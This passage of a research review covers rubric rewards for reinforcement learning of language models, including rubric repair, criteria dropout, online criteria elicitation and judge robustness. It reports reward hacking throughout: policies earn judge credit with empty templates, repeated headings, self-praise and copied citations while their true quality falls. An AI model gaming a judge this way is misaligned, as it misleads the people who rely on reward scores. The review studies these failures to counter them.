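To test the rubrics, the researchers counted how often each one gave the better of two responses a higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the initial rubrics to 77.1%; the best competing method reached 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a response that had them, accuracy was 71.7%. The gains were about 9 and 13 points on the two mathematics sets, but about 4 on each of the two chat sets, which are closer to subjective tasks.

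They then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for the unrepaired rubrics and 32.4% for the best competing method. GPT-4.1 judged all these results, with no human ratings, and the training judge was the closely related GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison covers only the finished policies, so it is indirect evidence that the repairs reduced hacking.

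The repairs take several model calls per round, but they are done only once per prompt and add no judge calls during GRPO. The main risk is that the model in step 3 flags a matter of taste as a defect, which would make the rubric penalise good responses. For instance, the rubric might reject a blunt opening line that would suit this neighbour.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can also exploit a criterion that is in the rubric, if the judge gives credit for it too easily. *Rubric Dropout* makes such criteria a less reliable source of reward. At each training step, it ignores a random share of the criteria when computing the reward, but always keeps at least three. It uses the same criteria for every rollout in a group, so the scores remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

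Suppose the rubric for the barking dog has five equally weighted criteria: clear organisation, an opening line, a suitable time to talk, allowance for a neighbour who doesn't know about the barking, and a next step. One of eight rollouts is an empty template with neat headings, which meets only the first criterion. Another gives good advice in a jumble and meets the other four. The remaining six meet none. If the program drops two criteria at each step, the advantages are:

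| Criteria in use | Share of steps | Template | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five (no dropout) | 100% | 0.27 | 2.40 |
| Organisation and two others | 60% | 0.84 | 2.18 |
| Three others | 40% | −0.35 | 2.47 |

Without dropout, GRPO reinforces the template every time. With dropout, it suppresses the template in 40% of steps, while the good advice always gets a large advantage. Even so, the template's average advantage rises from 0.27 to 0.36, because GRPO divides by a different standard deviation each time. Before that division, dropout multiplies both responses' average advantages by 0.6, so the ratio between them stays the same. Dropout also adds noise, which is much larger relative to the template's average advantage than to the good advice's. The paper suggests, as an intuition, that this slows the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion.

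To track hacking, the researchers tested the policy every 20 steps on prompts from a different benchmark. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, scored the same responses to provide a reference. In a medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy and no dropout, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

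A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern. If the training judge always scored 30 points too high, its curve would still fall whenever the true one fell, and a reference judge that always scored too low would only shift its own curve down. But a bias that depends on the text could produce it. The late responses were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and if the reference judge penalises these more than readers would, it would exaggerate the decline.

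These are the reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies, in per cent:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria reduces the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the policy lost 16 points after its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, but this requires a reference judge, or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, to detect the peak in time.

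The medical gains could be due to chance. The largest was 3 points, for a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without, but a repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1%. The science results are more convincing, with gains of 2 to 7 points for all three policy sizes and both dropout rates.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria reward tidy structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout therefore removes similar criteria together. It raised reference scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain again came from the medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy. Averaging the repeats of those runs reduces that gain to less than 1 point.

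Dropout mainly addresses judge error. It can't supply a missing criterion, so if the full rubric allows a visit at 3 a.m., every random subset of it does too. Models scored the results, as with RubricArmor, although physicians had written the criteria for the medical test.

### Adding criteria during training

Some gaps in a rubric are easier to see once the policy starts to exploit them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria at every training step. The method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from either the original model or the policy's previous version. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that step. For example, if the current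 policy has started to call its own advice "the most practical approach", a comparison with the original model could produce a criterion against self-praise.

The researchers justify this with a bound on the error that missing criteria cause in the policy's update:

$$\lVert g_{\text{full}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\ \sum_{k \in \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

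Here $g_{\text{full}}$ is the update under a complete rubric, $g_{\text{rubric}}$ is the update under the actual one, and $w_k$ is the weight of missing criterion $k$. Adding missing criteria lowers the limit on the error. But this assumes that the judge marks correctly and that each new criterion belongs in the complete rubric with the weight it was given. If a model invents a criterion, it may not belong there or its weight may be wrong.

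They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, starting from rubrics that people had written:

| Rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
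| Plus criteria from pairs (previous policy) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The paper's headline gain of about 8 points on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 to 3.5 points after adjusting for length, so longer responses may explain much of it. On the adjusted measure, the fixed list does almost as well as one of the two versions. In a separate run on expert questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which needs no judge, rose from 36.2% with human-written rubrics to at most 38.1%.

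Rezaei and colleagues used more human input than most. People wrote the rubrics and graded responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers used these grades to choose GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. But models judged the trained policies on the open-ended tests. The method also needs a fair amount of computation, because it makes eight comparisons per prompt at every step, generates extra responses and marks each rollout on about eight more criteria.

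*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each question from web search results, and these criteria remain in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the responses in a group together and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or facts that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria penalise exploits such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The program then deletes any new criterion that gives every response the same score, and keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most.

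Without the evolving criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. The method doesn't need a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the starting model, wrote the criteria and judged the responses, the trained model averaged 58.3 on four benchmarks after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. People had written or checked the benchmarks' rubrics. A higher training reward didn't reliably mean better benchmark results. Writing criteria for a whole group together should take fewer calls than eight separate comparisons.

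Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most suits GRPO, but it may also favour criteria that the judge marks erratically or that the policy is starting to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* tested a related method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts. In a single run, a modified version of POW3R had a late reference score of 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training.

Adding criteria also works only while some responses in the group avoid the exploit. Once every response praises itself, a criterion against self-praise lowers all the rewards equally, and the advantages stay the same because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

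### Training the rubric writer

Several 2026 methods train a model to write the criteria. In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one base model has two sets of add-on parameters, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. Each response's reward is its average score across several rubrics. The rubric writer earns reward when its criteria separate the responses, differ from one another, resemble a prewritten rubric and help the policy revise its answers. Similarity to the prewritten rubric matters because arbitrary criteria could also separate responses. The judge marks every response against every rubric, so eight responses and four rubrics require 32 markings instead of eight. Ding and colleagues report better results than with fixed rubrics, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing.

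*EvoRubric* (2026) trains a single set of parameters for both roles and stores useful criteria to reuse when the same prompt comes up again. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer only when the policy's rewards have stopped varying enough to be useful, rather than on a fixed schedule.

The effect of changing a rubric is hard to measure from a whole training run. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write video scripts, isolates this effect by starting two runs from the same checkpoint with the same data order, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric. The revision improved later scripts on fixed evaluation metrics at all three checkpoints tested.

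### Changing how the judge gives credit

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* addresses judge error by leaving fewer decisions to a judge model. The tasks are questions about images, such as reading a chart or solving a geometry problem, so many criteria have exact answers. For these, a model extracts a value from the response without being given the correct one, and a program compares the two. For the other criteria, a judge compares the response with a reference text. Neither model is given the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never states it. The reward also drops to zero if a response misses one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so points for minor criteria can't make up for a serious failure.

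The researchers tested the scoring on responses designed to deserve no credit. These are the shares that wrongly received it:

| Scoring method | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Correct values and images visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison by program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% in all three cases, so a test on ordinary responses alone would have missed the difference.

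With three sets of training data, the policies averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for training that rewarded only correct final answers. Most of the benchmarks have exact answers, so this result depends less on a model judge. But it doesn't show how much the safeguards improved on ordinary rubric scoring, because the comparison run had no rubric. The researchers also used the same benchmarks to pick each run's best checkpoint. The method would help less on subjective tasks. A program can check whether advice about the dog names a time to talk, but a judge still has to decide whether the opening line sounds friendly. The method also doesn't fill gaps in the rubric.

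Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, try to correct both judge error and vague criteria. They first measured how much a judge's verdict depends on whether the response contains the content a criterion requires. They had GPT-5.5 remove that content from 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of this credit may have been deserved, if the edits left traces of the content.

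Their judge therefore gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A separate small model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, which tests whether the response contains the necessary facts. Between training stages, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, and it rewrites vague criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if the new wording keeps the original meaning and improves agreement with reference judgements on held-out cases.

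The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6 to 20 points compared with GRPO using an unchanged judge. PubMedQA consists of medical research questions with known answers, so this gain doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. On the open-ended HealthBench-Hard, the gain was only about 2.5 to 3.2 points. The method also needs more scoring for every response. Its multiple-choice check depends on a list of facts that a response should contain, which is easier to write for a medical question than for a conversation with a neighbour.

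## What carries over to other tasks, users and judges

Suppose a policy has trained on requests for advice about work, such as how to ask for a pay rise, and its judge's scores have gone up. Whether the improvement generalises is really five questions, and each needs its own test:

| What is new | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | How to ask to work from home | Score answers to unseen requests of the same type |
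| Response format | Writing advice, after practice at picking the best of four answers | Train in one format and test in the other |
| Domain | A legal dispute or a mathematics problem | Test on a subject that the training prompts leave out |
| Users | Someone whose tastes played no part in training | Split the data by person and let the new people rate the answers |
| Evaluator | A different judge, or a person | Score the same answers with an evaluator that played no part in training |

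Every test needs the starting policy as a comparison. Published benchmarks often change more than one of the task, the users and the judge at once. If the policy trained on work advice does no better than the starting policy on legal questions scored by a new judge, the cause could be either the new subject or the new judge.

### New prompts and formats

Transfer is easiest to show on new prompts of the same type. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on model-written questions based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge received the source passage and a rubric, while the policy received only the question. On held-out questions, the average reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while supervised training on material from the same documents reached 41.8%. But the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B,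 scored the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts.

Even this kind of transfer can fail. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on ordinary user questions, each with its own rubric, and the policy's reward on held-out questions declined. The gap between training and held-out reward widened to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two-thirds of the criteria required specific facts, and the researchers think the policy memorised answers to the training questions. Bad habits can carry over more easily than good ones, as OpenAI found when creature metaphors spread to prompts without the Nerdy personality.

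Transfer between formats is less reliable. PersonaMem-v2's policy got worse at written answers when it was trained only on multiple choice. VMR-RLVR's policy did better on writing benchmarks, but its training also included writing full responses.

### From one domain to another

QUBRIC changes the training questions as well as the rubrics. A broad question gives a model little to build a rubric on, and simply asking the model to narrow the question can make things worse. In one case, a question about safe testosterone levels became a request for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. Every sampled response failed all six criteria, which left GRPO with no signal. QUBRIC narrows questions in four steps:

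1. Several stronger models answer the original question, and a model extracts the key points from their answers.
2. A model chooses one or two key points and writes a scenario in which they form the core of the right answer. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter's blood test.
3. A model compares a strong answer with the policy's own and turns the differences into criteria.
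4. A filter keeps only questions with a pass rate between 20 and 50% for the starting policy.

For the powerlifter, 10 of the 13 criteria separated good responses from bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 of these questions, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. They then tested it on moral dilemmas (MoReBench), Chinese legal practice (PLawBench) and reasoning about stories (MuSR):

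| Training | MoReBench | PLawBench | MuSR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.74 | 53.97 | 64.51 | 56.41 |
| Format rules that a program checks | 52.31 | 52.56 | 65.36 | 56.74 |
| Mathematics, with a length penalty | 48.74 | 54.01 | 65.46 | 56.07 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 53.10 | 56.41 | 64.73 | 58.08 |
| QUBRIC | 56.59 | 62.82 | 68.76 | 62.72 |

Each figure comes from a single run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the first two benchmarks, but MuSR has exact answers, so its gain of 4.25 points doesn't depend on a judge. The rewritten questions are less subjective than the originals because each has a definite core answer, so the experiment is better evidence for transfer from concrete problems to law and ethics than for transfer from questions of taste.

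The researchers argue that the policy learned a more structured way of reasoning, not legal knowledge. On PLawBench, it gained 12.6 points on drafting documents and 10.7 on advising clients, but only 3.2 on case analysis, which depends more on recall. But within case analysis, the score for citing the right statutes rose by 3.8 points, about as much as the score for reasoning (3.7). The policy is unlikely to have learned Chinese statutes from general questions. More complete answers could explain the increases in both the statute and reasoning scores, and the comparison doesn't control for answer length.

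Bhattarai and colleagues also tested transfer on four benchmarks with known answers. Their policy gained 0.9 points on GSM8K, 2.8 on MATH, 8.7 on GPQA Main and 8.1 on GPQA Diamond. They suggest that training on scientific documents helped most with scientific questions.

But GPQA questions have four options, and the starting model scored only 25.2% and 24.2% on the two versions, about what guessing would give. A policy could improve on that just by finishing its answer and stating a letter clearly, and the paper doesn't break down the errors. The two GPQA gains also overlap, because Diamond is a subset of Main, and the Diamond gain is 16 questions out of 198. The supervised model wasn't evaluated on these tests, so it is unclear whether GRPO or exposure to the scientific material produced the gains.

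### Between checkable and subjective tasks

By 2025, reinforcement learning on mathematics had taught models to reason at length before answering. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that this skill carried over poorly to everyday requests, so they trained models to reason on those requests directly. The policy planned each response before writing it, and a reward model scored only the final text. After GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with planning and 45.6 without it. Planning helped less with creative writing, where the model scored 84.3 with it and 83.6 without. When training started from the base version of Llama, the policy scored higher on creative writing without planning (84.2) than with it (80.9).

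They also compared training on chat, mathematics and an equal mixture. These are the results with planning, starting from a base Llama model that had first learned from about 6,000 sample responses:

| GRPO prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

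Mathematics training hardly changed the chat scores. Chat training also hardly changed the mathematics score, except when it was done without planning, which raised the score from 13.0 to 18.8. Training on a mixture of the two tasks gave worse chat results than training on chat alone. This may be because every run lasted 120 steps, so the mixed run included only half as much chat training, rather than because the tasks conflict.

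*Where and What to Reward?* later found much more transfer, using PPO with 5,000 prompts per run. Mathematics training with checked answers raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, although chat training with a reward model raised it to 61.2. Chat training also raised the model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 79.2, almost matching the 79.8 from mathematics training.

The starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Qwen3-4B-Base had no fine-tuning for conversation, so almost any training that taught it to give a complete answer could help. Bhaskar and colleagues started from a model that could already do this.

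*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), which derives its rewards from reference texts, also finds that training on open-ended tasks transfers better to mathematics than mathematics training does to open-ended tasks. With mathematics training alone, the average score on open-ended tasks was 22.6, well below the 30.7 from mixed training. With open-ended training alone, the average score on mathematics was 49.8, close to the 51.9 from mixed training.

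Training on checkable tasks can also lower scores on open-ended ones. In the QUBRIC comparison, training on format rules raised the score on IFEval, which checks explicit instructions, from 84.0 to 89.4, but lowered the creative-writing score on ArenaHard from 51.6 to 42.5. Training on preferences can lower IFEval scores instead. Bhaskar and colleagues found that GRPO with planning reduced their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 72.3 to 57.1. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response followed an instruction such as avoiding commas.

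The order of training matters too. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while training on questions from many subjects after chat lowered it only to 60.4.

### Changing the judge

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a gain from training would hold up under a different judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 320 complex instructions with expert-written criteria, using groups of eight rollouts and Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. On 81 held-out instructions, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They then sampled new responses from the original and trained models and had GPT-5.4-mini score them. The gain fell from 0.039 to 0.023, and a gain that small could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

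This doesn't prove that the policy had adapted to its training judge. The researchers had chosen the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 instructions, which probably inflated the first figure, and new responses would remove some of that inflation. Scoring the original responses with GPT-5.4-mini would isolate the effect of the judge, and scoring the new ones with Gemini-3-Flash would isolate the effect of resampling.

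Zhang and colleagues changed the judge during training instead. They trained QUBRIC policies with three different judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated them all:

| Training judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

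The policy trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ArenaHard scores of the three and tied for the lowest on PLawBench. It should have had an advantage here if the policies had mainly learned their own judges' quirks, so this is good evidence that the gains aren't specific to one judge. But training lasted only 60 steps, and policies in other studies took hundreds of steps to exploit their judges. All three runs also used the same rubrics, so any flaw in the criteria could affect all three.

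The size of a gain still depends on the judge. QUBRIC's default version scored 8.9 points above the starting policy on PLawBench with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, but only 4.2 points above it with Sonnet 4.6, which gave lower scores overall. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the chat-trained policy led the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval by 31.3 points with one outside judge and 13.0 with another. Part of that drop occurred because the second judge gave both policies far fewer wins. The ratio of their odds of winning fell less, from 3.7 to 2.9.

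A second judge is of little use if it has the same preferences as the first. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that standard judges, and even generated rubrics, underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. Two such judges could both give a policy higher scores when its writing had only moved closer to the style they both reward.

QUBRIC's two judges mostly erred in opposite directions. When annotators checked 100 verdicts, 16 of Qwen3-235B's 17 wrong verdicts were too generous, while 13 of Claude Sonnet 4's 14 were too strict. This makes it less likely that both judges rewarded the same unmet criteria. However, the annotators could see the judges' verdicts, and they checked individual criteria rather than the quality of the prose.

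### Longer responses and existing ability

A policy can also score higher on many benchmarks just by writing more. In Bhaskar and colleagues' runs from the base Llama model, GRPO added about 170 words per response, with or without planning. The added length may therefore explain part of what both policies gained from GRPO, but not the advantage of planning. The share of responses containing self-praise also rose, by 22 percentage points with planning and 11 without.

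Longer responses don't always explain higher scores. Rao and Callison-Burch's policy improved while its responses became a third shorter. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the chat-trained policy still beat the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting.

Another possibility is that training only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. One way to test this is to give the starting model many attempts at each problem and see whether it catches up. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base still trailed the chat-trained policy after 32 attempts. But training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and training on 5,000 raised it only to 79.2. This quick gain suggests that chat training mostly drew out mathematical ability the model already had. The test with many attempts is harder to run on poems or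 advice, because someone has to pick the best of the 32.

The starting model also affects which skills improve, so a large gain for one model is a poor guide to what another will gain. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained four models on the same prompts, using a reward that combined rubrics, an overall score and checks by code. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. On a creative-writing benchmark, Qwen3-4B gained 20.4 points but only reached 79.8, while GLM-4.7-Flash started at 80.4 and gained 2.9. On Arena-Hard, GLM gained 19.5 points and Qwen 7.3.

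### Human raters and new users

Few of these studies asked people to compare the finished policies, and those that did used small samples. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked three models' responses to 50 WildBench requests without knowing which model wrote each response. Their 8-billion-parameter policy with planning beat the one without planning on 31 of the 50 requests (62%). Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

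The blind human ranking also differed from the automatic scores. The judge scored the policy without planning well above Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the full WildBench test (33.2 against 16.3), but in the blind ranking it beat the larger model on only 40% of requests. The ranking left out the policy before GRPO training, so it can't show how much people thought GRPO improved the responses.

*RARE* evaluated video scripts more carefully. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three independent ratings per pair. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so people can agree fairly well about creative work. But both scripts in each pair came from trained policies, so these ratings also don't compare the trained models with the starting model.

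In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), ten volunteers preferred a new training method to two older ones. But the method trains a policy to imitate another model, so the result is weak evidence about rewards from rubrics.

Evidence about new users is weaker still. GPT-5 generated even the unseen personas in PersonaMem-v2's test. None of the personalisation studies described above trained a model on data from one group of real people and then asked a different group whether its responses suited them.

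Such a test would have to split the data by person, because a policy can learn someone's tastes from their other requests. People left out of training would rate unlabelled responses from the personalised policy, the starting policy with the same access to their history, and a policy trained without personal information. The comparison with the starting policy would show whether training helped, and the comparison with the policy trained without personal information would show whether personalisation helped.
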